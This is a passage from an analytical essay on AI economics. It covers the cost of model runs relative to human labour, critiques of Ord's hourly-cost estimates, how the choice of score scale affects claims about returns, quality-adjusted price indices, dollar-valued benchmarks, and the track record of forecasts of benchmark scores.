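Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much of the rise in scores was due to higher spending. Among models on the price-performance frontier, log-odds on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year. With cost held constant, the rise was 0.68, so about half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending. On the AIME exam, holding cost constant made much less difference, reducing the annual rise from 2.6 to 2.2. A model limited to $0.10 on that exam did about as well as a model limited to $1 had done three months earlier.

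The finding that half of progress on GPQA Diamond came from spending more describes a mix of cheap and expensive models, and may not apply to the models that set records. Among the seven record-setting models, log-odds rose by 1.00 a year whether or not the analysis allowed for cost. This doesn't refute the result from the larger sample, because seven models are too few to separate the effects of time and spending when spending rose over time.

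Gundlach and colleagues suggest that AIME and SWE-bench scores rose at fixed cost because reinforcement learning improved the models without directly raising the cost of running them. This is hard to reconcile with the view, shared by Ord and Denain, that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. Both could be true if models learned to use each token better while also learning to use more tokens.

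### Ord's hourly costs

A benchmark question takes a person about as long to answer in 2026 as it did in 2024, but the tasks that time horizons refer to get longer as models improve, so some increase in cost is expected. In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord therefore calculates what models cost per hour of work. He divides the cost of a task at the model's 50 percent time horizon by the length of that horizon in human working time.

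Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR lets a model run until its performance has leveled off, and sometimes long after that, to find the best it can do. He instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against cost with both axes logarithmic. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Their best rate is $120 an hour.

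On such a chart, every line with a slope of 1 represents a constant hourly cost, and lines further to the left are cheaper. Ord moved one of these lines until it just touched a model's curve, and called the point of contact, where the model's hourly cost is lowest, its "sweet spot". Before the sweet spot, spending 10 percent more lengthens the feasible task by more than 10 percent, and after it by less.

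Ord also needed a point where the curve has practically flattened. He chose the "saturation point", where the slope has fallen to one tenth, so a 10 percent increase in cost lengthens the task by only 1 percent. Doubling the cost lengthens the task by about 7 percent, so the hourly cost nearly doubles. He acknowledges that one tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

| Model | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost further along the curve |
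|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | about $13, for tasks of about 45 minutes | $120, for tasks of 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350, for tasks of 1.5 hours |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task. The longer task costs nearly 25 times as much but is less than three times as long. At its full horizon, o3 costs about $525 per task, nearly three times the human price, and fails half the time.

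Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If the pattern continued, METR's trend would show what is possible at almost any price, and affordable AI would fall further and further behind it.

He had doubts about his own data. The OpenAI models looked surprisingly expensive, and METR had only estimated some of their costs, based on the costs of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. A similar chart based on token counts showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. Without o3 and GPT-5, much of the upward trend would disappear.

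### What successful runs cost

METR also publishes token counts for most of its individual runs. A 2026 reanalysis used these counts and current market prices for tokens to estimate the cost of each run, then divided it by what METR's human professionals would have cost on the same task. For recent models, successful runs on tasks near the 50 percent horizon typically cost about 3 percent of the human price. That share did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

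A successful GPT-5 run on a task of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

The difference comes from how METR drew its chart. It ran each model once with a large budget. For each lower budget, it counted every run that had not finished within that budget as a failure and recalculated the horizon. The horizontal axis shows the most a model may spend on any one task, and most tasks take much less than that.

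The horizon also depends on tasks much longer than itself. When a larger budget lets a model finish a few four-hour tasks, those successes flatten the fitted curve of success against task length and move its 50 percent point to a longer task length. Raising GPT-5's budget beyond $10 lengthened its horizon mainly through successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's calculation in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. According to the reanalysis, this overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

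An overstatement that varies so much from model to model could create a trend or hide one. It makes Ord's levels unreliable and weakens his evidence that hourly costs are rising. His numbers still show how large a budget someone must allow to get a model's full published horizon.

The 3 percent figure also has a weakness, because it counts only successful runs and a model may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for it. Among successful runs, longer tasks cost a smaller share of the human price than shorter ones, probably because models finish only the easiest long tasks.

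Including failures raised the typical cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose attempts at tasks they never solved were expensive, but changed little for most other models. At a success rate of 50 percent, there is one failure for every success. If a failure cost ten times as much as a success, the cost per success would rise from 3 percent of the human price to still only 33 percent.

A better test limits spending in advance. The reanalysis fitted one curve for the chance that a model completes a task of a given length and another for the chance that a successful run stays within a spending cap. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a success within the cap, and the "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which that chance is at least 50 percent. With caps of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human price, the affordable horizon doubled about every 3.0 to 3.3 months, almost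 the same as without a cap.

This answers most of the objection about failures. If a company stops every run at 1/32 of the human price and half the runs succeed, each success costs at most about 6 percent of the human price. But someone still has to notice the failures and do that half of the work. If a person does it at full price, the total is 53 percent of the original cost before any checking, and the model accounts for only about 3 points of that.

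The evidence for a flat trend is stronger than the evidence for exactly 3 percent. METR used different scaffolds for different models, and the reanalysis had to assume equal numbers of input and output tokens because METR records only the total. The resulting errors could easily double or halve the estimate for one model, but they would hide a large increase only if they grew steadily from model to model.

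### Longer tasks or more money per hour

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Denain credits in a footnote, points out that even high initial costs have to be compared with what people would cost on the same task. A model can cost more to run because its tasks are longer, in which case people would cost more too, or because each hour's worth of work costs more. Only the second kind of increase makes AI less competitive with people.

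Suppose a person costs $120 an hour. One model finishes a one-hour task for $6, and its successor finishes an eight-hour task for $48. The second task costs eight times as much, but both models cost 5 percent of what a person would. If the successor needed $480, its task would cost 80 times as much as the first, with a factor of 8 from the longer task and a factor of 10 from higher spending per hour of task length. That tenfold rise would bring the model to half the human price, and another would make it five times as expensive as a person.

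At the growth rate METR measures for the period since 2024, tasks at the horizon get about 17 times longer each year. If models always cost the same fraction of what people charge, the cost of a task at the horizon would rise just as fast. A chart of those costs would look alarming, even though AI would be exactly as competitive with people as before.

This explanation doesn't account for the rise of 3 to 18 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found. Their benchmarks contain the same tasks throughout, so the cost of the best models really did rise relative to the cost of people. That need not contradict the reanalysis, which covers different tasks and uses typical successes instead of record scores. The amounts also started small. A question on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 in January 2025, which pays for nine seconds of a person's time at $120 an hour. Such costs can rise for several years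 before they matter to a user who would otherwise hire an expert.

METR's July note describes the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same amount of money. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because agents' performance curves flatten sooner. On the chart Ord used, GPT-5's curve meets the human line at about $240, or two hours of human work. Given the problems with that chart, the real crossing point was probably higher. The measure stops working once agents do better than people at every budget, since the curves then never cross.

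### Whether high first costs last

Every model in Ord's chart was among the best when it came out, so the chart can't show what happens to a capability's cost afterward. Denain replies that the cost falls quickly, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a complex web application that cost $50,000 to build with the first AI capable of it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

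The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall for several reasons. Developers can train smaller models to match older, larger ones, or train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software and chips make each token cheaper to produce. These savings multiply, so modest improvements in each can greatly reduce the total cost.

Denain doesn't expect the fall to continue at this rate indefinitely. Below some size, a model probably can't do strong general work as an agent, however well its developer distills it. Roodman and Bye's finding that costs fall more slowly after the first two years is consistent with such a limit, though it could equally reflect the end of the early price premium.

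Ord and Denain disagree less than their titles suggest. Ord accepts that the cost of a capability falls after it first appears, but he worries about how long users will have to wait before they can afford it. That wait stays the same if the best models cost a constant share of what a human would charge for the same work, but it grows with each new capability if that share rises faster than prices fall.

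On METR's tasks up to early 2026, the evidence favors a constant share. There is much less evidence for work that takes days, because METR had few such tasks and models completed even fewer. Evidence is also thin for work that a program can't score, where checking the output may cost more than running the model. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task more broadly, but had token counts from only one point in time, and the results could not show whether the price was rising or falling.

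There is also no agreement on what would happen if companies spent much more. Companies paying 3 percent of the human price could spend ten times as much on each task and still save money. If newer models can turn that money into longer or more reliable work, as predicted in the reanalysis, METR's trend understates what businesses could already afford. But most of Ord's curves are nearly flat by the end, which suggests that extra spending would add little. It is uncertain whether this holds for the newest models, because GPT-5 was still improving when METR's run stopped.

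## Why the return on spending depends on the scale chosen

Two people who agree on every cost and every score can still disagree about whether extra spending achieved much, because they measure the gain on different scales. Suppose four models cost $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 a task and have the scores of the earlier imaginary model whose log-odds rose by 1 each year:

| Cost per task | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
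|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (percent) | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 |
| Gain in points | – | 23 | 15 | 7 |
| Points per added dollar | – | 2.6 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Odds (successes per failure) | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Odds cubed | 1 | 20 | 403 | 8,103 |

The gains shrink in points but stay constant in log-odds. If returns are measured as the gain in points per added dollar, they fall to about a three-hundredth of their starting level.

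The gains in log-odds and odds per added dollar fall too, by factors of 100 and about 14. But if we measure capability by the cube of the odds, the gain per added dollar is four times as large in the last step as in the first. This scale ranks the four models in the same order as the others, and no benchmark result could prove it wrong, though it may seem contrived. The models and their costs are the same in every row, so whether returns diminish depends partly on the scale.

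### Order and spacing

Costs and scores are different kinds of number. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, only the order matters, so any change that preserves the order is harmless. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal distances also represent equal differences, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as Stevens's example of counting pennies, also has a true zero, so $1,000 is ten times $100.

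Stevens also points out that a scale isn't an interval scale if it would serve its purpose just as well with every value squared or cubed. A capability score that people use only to rank models is therefore ordinal.

A percentage can be on either kind of scale. As a count of solved tasks, it has a true zero, and 88 solved tasks are twice as many as 44. But it may only rank models by ability, because a different mix of easy and hard tasks would change the gaps between them. Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scale types for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that the usual way of applying them fails to answer the early criticisms. Stevens was less strict than some of his followers. He thought banning averages of ordinal scores would serve no good purpose, since they often lead to useful results, but he urged caution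 about the conclusions.

When scores are averaged across benchmarks, the choice of scale can even change the order of models. Suppose model A scores 50 and 99 percent on two benchmarks, and model B scores 74 and 76 percent. B has the higher average score, 75 percent against 74.5. In log-odds, A is well ahead, with an average of 2.3 against 1.1.

Economists have had a similar argument about schoolchildren's test scores. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, imagine a perfect test of three skills that children always learn in the same order, such as reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin. Counting the skills a child has learned gives a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the steps between scores need not be equal.

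In one example, two groups of 20 children take a test of three skills. Each group has two children with no skills and two with all three. Of the other 16, the weaker group has 14 with one skill and two with two skills, while the stronger group has two with one skill and 14 with two. Counting skills puts the gap between the groups at 0.73 standard deviations. If the second skill is worth almost nothing, the gap disappears. If only the second skill matters, the gap is 1.20. The children's answers are compatible with any gap between zero and 1.20.

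The same problem affects real data. In one American survey, the gap in reading scores between Black and white children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. Bond and Lang found plausible ways to rescale the scores that kept every child's rank but reversed this growth. In a second survey, rescaling greatly reduced the gap's growth in the early school years.

Researchers can keep to conclusions that hold on every scale, assume they know how ability is distributed, or tie the scores to an outcome that people care about. The first option is safe but often uninformative. Epoch AI's capability index resembles the second, since it assumes that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in capability.

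Bond and Lang later tried the third response in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, where they counted each score as the average amount of education that children with that score eventually got. The gap still grew rapidly in the early years, but once they corrected for measurement error, it was large and roughly constant. Tying scores to an outcome gives the distances between them a meaning, but the result can still depend heavily on how researchers treat measurement error.

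### Claims that survive a change of scale

A claim about AI progress stays true when benchmark scores are rescaled if it uses the scores only to rank models or to set a threshold. For example, it might say that one model beats another on a benchmark, that a model is the best available for under $100 a task, or that the cheapest way to score 88 percent costs a tenth of what it did last year. The last claim includes a ratio, but rescaling the scores doesn't change it because it compares dollars at a fixed score.

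Phrases such as "twice as capable", "points per dollar" and "progress slowed by half this year" all depend on the distances between scores. So does the complaint that each equal gain takes exponentially more resources, because someone has to decide which gains are equal. Stating the scores themselves avoids this problem. In the example, going from 88 to 95 percent multiplied the cost by ten, whichever scale is used.

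### A price index that depends on spacing

Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* shows how much the choice of spacing can matter in practice. It combines 21,024 list prices for AI models with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026.

The simplest kind of price index, called a "matched-model" index, follows each model's own price from month to month. This index fell by only 0.07 a year in logs, or 7 percent, because companies rarely change the price of a model already on sale. If a new model is much better than an old one but launches at the same price, buyers get more for their money, but the index does not change.

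Zhu's main index is "hedonic", meaning that it adjusts prices for quality with a regression:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

β is how much more buyers pay for an extra unit of capability, and the month effects trace the price at constant capability. Suppose a unit of capability adds 0.56 to the log price, which is a typical value in Zhu's main results. A model one unit better would then normally cost 75 percent more. If it launches at the old price instead, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 43 percent.

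By this method, prices fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models. Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and there was no decline from January to July 2026.

The capability scale depends on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of them for signs of contamination, and six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if some models had trained on the questions. As noted earlier, removing the six hardly affected the ranking of models. It changed the price index much more, by an amount that depended on how Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates:

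| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly fall in logs, all ten benchmarks | Without the six suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Draw random values from each model's plausible range (main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Move uncertain estimates toward the average for new models that month | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Take the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The removal cut the rate by 0.40 and 0.51 under the last two treatments, but by 0.17 under the main method, with an interval that includes zero. Zhu does not know which treatment is right, but notes that the random draws understate the link between capability and price.

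The index changed because β, the price of each unit of capability, changed. If the estimates are exact, β fell by half, but the average capability of models on sale rose by about the same amount with or without the six benchmarks. Three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 would keep their ranks if the values became 1, 2 and 9, but the same prices would then imply a much lower price per unit. The test can't show that the six benchmarks were contaminated, since models from different years also differ in other ways.

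These figures replace those in the first version of the paper, which gave a yearly fall of 0.73. That version included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Much of the apparent fall that month was due to the change of source.

A fall of 40 percent a year is still far smaller than the 13-fold (92 percent) yearly fall Roodman found in the lowest price for a given level of performance. Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, including models that may have few buyers left. If one company launches an equally good model at a hundredth of the usual price, the lowest price falls by 99 percent, but the average over a hundred listings barely moves. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a related index fell about 7-fold a year (1.94 in logs) when Zhu weighted the models equally and about 22-fold (3.07 in logs) when he weighted them by use,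 though the sample is small and comes from a single marketplace.

Averaging is only part of the explanation, because even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell fairly slowly. The log of the lowest price per token fell by 0.46 a year among models above the January 2025 median capability, and by 0.84 a year among those above the 75th percentile. Roodman's estimate also counts savings from using fewer tokens, and it covers a longer period and different performance levels. Zhu's data on the cost of completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test his result.

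Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, use prices and sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, to estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell about 70 percent a year. They agree with Zhu that the fall came from new models rather than price cuts on old ones, so the cause of the decline seems better established than its speed.

### Putting a dollar value on the work

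Bond and Lang's third response is most direct when the outcome is money. A buyer might value a success at a fixed sum more than a failure. Switching from the $1 model to the $10 model costs $9 and raises the chance of success by 23 points, so it pays if that sum is above $39. Switching from the $10 model to the $100 model pays only if the sum is above $600, and switching from there to the $1,000 model pays only if it is above about $12,900. Each point is worth the same amount to this buyer, so the returns on spending really do diminish steeply.

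Another buyer might need a model to complete ten tasks in a row. If mistakes are independent, the four models succeed 0.1, 4, 28 and 60 percent of the time. The gain from each tenfold increase in cost then grows, from 4 percentage points to 24 to 32. Both buyers measure value in dollars, but they get different returns from the same models because they need different things.

A benchmark can also value tasks at what people earn for doing them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. It values each task at the estimated time an expert needs, about seven hours on average, multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. Experts compared the work of models and professionals on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. In October 2025, they judged 47.6 percent of the best model's results to be as good as or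 better than the professional's.

The share of wins against any one baseline cannot exceed 100 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues say this measure still has no upper limit, because they could replace the human baseline with stronger and stronger models, but a point gained against one baseline need not equal a point gained against the next. They also found that the scores of OpenAI's best models rose roughly in a straight line over time, as they would in the middle of an S-curve.

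The benchmark is more useful for estimating savings. In one of its scenarios, an expert tries the model first and does the task alone if the result is not good enough. Suppose the expert earns $60 an hour, the task takes seven hours and checking the result takes one. With a single try and a 47.6 percent chance of an acceptable result, the expected labor cost is $60 + 0.524 × $420, or about $280, instead of $420. Each additional percentage point in the success rate saves another $4.20, whether the rate is 50 percent or 95 percent, but checking still costs $60.

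The tasks are unusually self-contained, though, with all the context in the instructions and no need to talk to a client or colleague. Wages are also an imperfect measure of value, because they are the price of a worker's time rather than the worth of the result, and they could fall once AI does the same work cheaply.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and games, for which professionals had charged $143,991 in total. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the money, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 (1.7 against 2.1 percent) but earned more ($1,180 against $858). Weighting projects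 by price can therefore change the order of models, although these two differed by only one completed project.

By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best result to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a gain of 13 percentage points, a sixfold increase in completed projects, or a gain of 2.0 in log-odds, the same log-odds gain as going from 50 to 88 percent. Some of the gain came from better software around the model and more money per attempt. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 on the leaderboard described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average price of $632.60. The actual cost was lower because the testers chose the limit so that most attempts would not reach it.

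Mazeika and colleagues also proposed a measure called "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the total cost of the projects when each goes to the cheapest worker able to do it. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose an agent costs $50 per attempt and completes 16 of 100 projects priced at $600 each. Autoflation is 14.7 percent, but a client who can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed saves only 7.7 percent, before paying anyone to check the results.

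The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, while people gave it 6.25 percent. Earlier models had averaged about 3 percent by either method, so GPT-5.5 appeared about six times as successful as its predecessors under the AI judge, but only about twice as successful under human evaluation. A company could probably use the judge to choose a model well, but it would greatly overestimate its savings if it relied on the judge's success rates.

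Success rates did not fall on projects that take people more hours, so METR's method of measuring capability by task length did not work here. Current models could finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI's earlier *How close is AI to taking my job* had used one researcher's tasks in the same way, because benchmarks all seemed to run into the same bottlenecks. A pass mark like this is closer to an employer's decision than an index is, but six failures alone don't show how close the models came to passing. Models can improve for a long time without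 passing, then become useful all at once when they do.

### Whether value grows faster than capability

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was much more optimistic in his 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

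"Linearly increasing intelligence" has no fixed meaning if levels of intelligence can only be ranked. But Altman's first observation provides a unit, since intelligence rises by one step whenever resources multiply by a fixed factor. The claim can then be restated as a relationship between dollars spent and dollars of value. Returns diminish if each tenfold increase in spending multiplies value by five, and are constant if it multiplies value by ten. In a super-exponential relationship, the multiplier itself would have to keep growing, for example from 10 to 20 to 40. This could in principle be tested against data, but the essay gives none.

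Ord accepts part of the argument, allowing that financial returns may scale much better than technical measures do. He adds in the Forethought essay that if financial returns grew faster than spending, this would also explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

Ord was less convinced by OpenAI's evidence. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a reader asked him about two charts in which OpenAI's computing power and revenue both tripled each year. Ord replied that if compute caused the revenue, revenue would be almost exactly proportional to compute. He found that implausible because revenue also depends on competitors, prices and the supply of new customers. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute the company could afford. His explanation is plausible, but we can't tell which caused the other just because both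 grew together. Proportional growth also wouldn't support Altman's stronger claim, since it means constant returns.

The same reader raised a problem with valuing AI by human wages. At a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, so the added value can't keep up if doubling the length more than doubles the cost. By the rough estimate from Ho and colleagues' formulas, ten times the training compute makes feasible tasks about four times longer, so each is worth only about four times as much. The reader considered the constant wage an implausible simplification. The calculation also covers only a single task, while a developer pays for training once and can sell the model's work millions of times. Total returns depend on how many more tasks customers buy when the model improves.

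The return on spending also depends on what competitors sell. Zhang and colleagues tracked the weekly revenue of individual models on OpenRouter. A frontier model's share of revenue typically halved within twelve weeks and fell by about 96 percent in a year, even though its trained parameters don't wear out and it still answers as well as it did at release. Newer models from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share.

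The fall in revenue itself was much smaller, because the marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year. Among frontier models still on sale after a year, the median model's revenue fell only 8 percent. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the drop would have been 67 to 78 percent. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. The decline also varied by use, with a half-life of nine weeks in programming and no decline in translation.

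If these results hold more widely, no fixed curve can convert a capability score into dollars. A model's earnings depend on what else is on sale as well as on its score, so a small lead in capability can be worth a great deal for a few months and very little afterward. This may help explain why developers pay ten times as much for a few extra points. Some of their return is revenue taken from rivals, which adds nothing to the total value of AI. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this revenue is about three-quarters as large as the benefit that buyers get from better models without paying for it. By that estimate, which depends on their simplified model of demand and pricing, competition between developers produces too little investment in new models.

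## Forecasting from bounded scores and growing inputs

A forecaster must first decide whether to predict a score, a task length, a price or a sum of money, because getting one right doesn't guarantee getting another right. An employer could have forecast Epoch AI's capability index perfectly and still misjudged when a model could do the job, since the two models that led the index failed the test of real work in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

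A forecast from benchmark scores takes six steps:

1. Choose the quantity to forecast.
2. Choose a scale on which past progress is close to a straight line.
3. Fit the trend.
4. Identify the inputs behind the trend and ask how fast they will grow.
5. Convert the result back to a score, a date or a price.
6. State the error, including the chance that the trend changes.

Suppose the best model scores 10 percent on a benchmark. For a model to score 90 percent, the log-odds have to rise from −2.2 to 2.2, or by 4.4. If the benchmark has a slope of 4 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the best model has to improve by 1.1 units, which takes two years at 0.55 units a year. The 95 percent interval for that rate, 0.45 to 0.67, gives 1.6 to 2.4 years. This range is too narrow because it leaves out errors in the slope and any change in the pace of progress. With a slope of 3, for example,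 the same rise would take 2.7 years.

### Three curves through the same points

Different curves can fit early scores equally well and then diverge. In this invented example, the best scores in years 0, 1 and 2 are 12, 20 and 30 percent, and the later columns are predictions:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12 | 21 | 30 | 39 | 57 | 75 | 102 |
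| Straight line in log-odds | 12 | 20 | 30 | 43 | 71 | 88 | 98 |
| S-curve with a free ceiling | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 53 | 58 | 60 |

All three curves pass within a point of every observed score. On a benchmark of 500 questions, chance alone moves a score of 30 percent by about two points, so the data can't show which curve is right. The predictions are still within five points of each other in year 3, but by year 10 they range from 60 percent to an impossible 102 percent.

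"Free" means that the software fits the ceiling along with the curve's position and steepness. The best fit here has a ceiling of exactly 60 percent, but that figure is mostly noise. If the score in year 2 had been 31 percent instead of 30, the fitted ceiling would have been 83 percent, and with a score of 32 percent it would have been 140 percent. Scores contain very little information about the ceiling until the curve starts to flatten, so it is safer to estimate the ceiling from an audit of the answer keys.

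The log-odds trend is usually the best default. Its forecasts stay between 0 and 100 percent, and steady growth in log-odds describes the benchmark results of 2023 to 2025 fairly well. But extrapolating the trend can't predict a new method that moves scores off it.

### How past forecasts did

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters took part through the platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first predictions with the results.

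On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022. The result was 50.3 percent, close to what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was about 68 percent. The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely. But models improved more slowly than they expected at recognizing images altered to fool them.

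Working in log-odds would not have prevented the error on MATH. The forecasters expected a gain of about 0.7 in log-odds, and the actual gain was 2.6. A single model, Minerva, produced that gain by raising the record from about 7 to 50 percent on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps like this, a forecast for one date can be badly wrong in either direction.

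Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the miss. Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Hypermind's software limited how wide forecasters could make their distributions, but the forecaster Eli Lifland thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested starting forecasts from the history of other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year.

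Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. He looked at past trends, listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimated how many points each might add. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. His reasoning about MATH was less accurate than his forecast. He had found a gain of 14 points easy to imagine, but the record rose by several points more, to 69.6 percent, and he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, so two good results don't prove that listing the sources improved his forecasts.

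In a newer test, 421 survey respondents, many early in their AI careers, predicted results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the results. The last two columns here show how far each forecast was above (+) or below (−) the result.

| Benchmark | Median forecast (percent) | Result (percent) | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
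|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40 | 40.7 | −0.7 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88 | 80.9 | +7.1 | +0.55 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60 | 72.6 | −12.6 | −0.57 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62 | 82 | −20 | −1.03 |

In percentage points, the error on SWE-bench Verified looks much smaller than the one on OSWorld. In log-odds they are about the same size.

Many respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because such scores might suggest that their models were good at hacking. These respondents were predicting what companies would report rather than what models could do. Others failed to extrapolate the existing trend.

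Even specialists who had run SWE-bench Verified many times didn't know where its ceiling was. Some respondents expected scores to climb quickly to a ceiling of around 90 percent. Epoch AI doubted that flawed tasks explained the shortfall, partly because the many models it had tested had together solved 87 percent of the tasks. OpenAI's later audit suggested a ceiling as low as 83.6 percent, but Mythos 5 then scored 95.5 percent.

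Respondents did worse at forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, revenue would have reached only $19.2 billion at the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed. Unlike a benchmark score, revenue has no upper limit, so the rest of the error came from underestimating growth.

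Past errors also give a rough idea of how wide a forecast's range should be. The largest of the four benchmark errors in 2025 was about one unit of log-odds. Allowing one unit either way turns a one-year forecast of 70 percent into a range from 46 to 86 percent. Four benchmarks in one year are weak evidence for this rule, and the 2022 forecast for MATH was off by 1.9 units.

An index built from many benchmarks should be easier to forecast, because a jump on one benchmark moves it less. Ho and colleagues tested this by taking the trend in estimated capability up to September 2024 and extending it by a year, which gave a forecast that was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen the most pessimistic starting point, just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

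The trend also forecast the first year after GPT-5 well. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. The trend's rise of 0.55 units a year is about 13 index points, which implied a score of about 164 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Lee.

Longer forecasts are much less certain, especially after conversion to another scale. Ho and colleagues extended their line to about 4.4 units in October 2028 and converted this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The time horizon grows exponentially with capability in their formula, so an error of 0.2 units roughly doubles or halves the predicted horizon. The prediction also goes far beyond the tasks METR has used to measure horizons.

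### The inputs behind a year of progress

A fitted line says nothing about why capability rose, so the next step is to split the trend into its inputs. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the formula relating compute to capability gives

yearly gain = Δ*b* + *k* ln *g*

Here Δ*b* is the yearly gain from algorithms and data, about 0.30 units, and *k* is 0.168.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms and data | Total |
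|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
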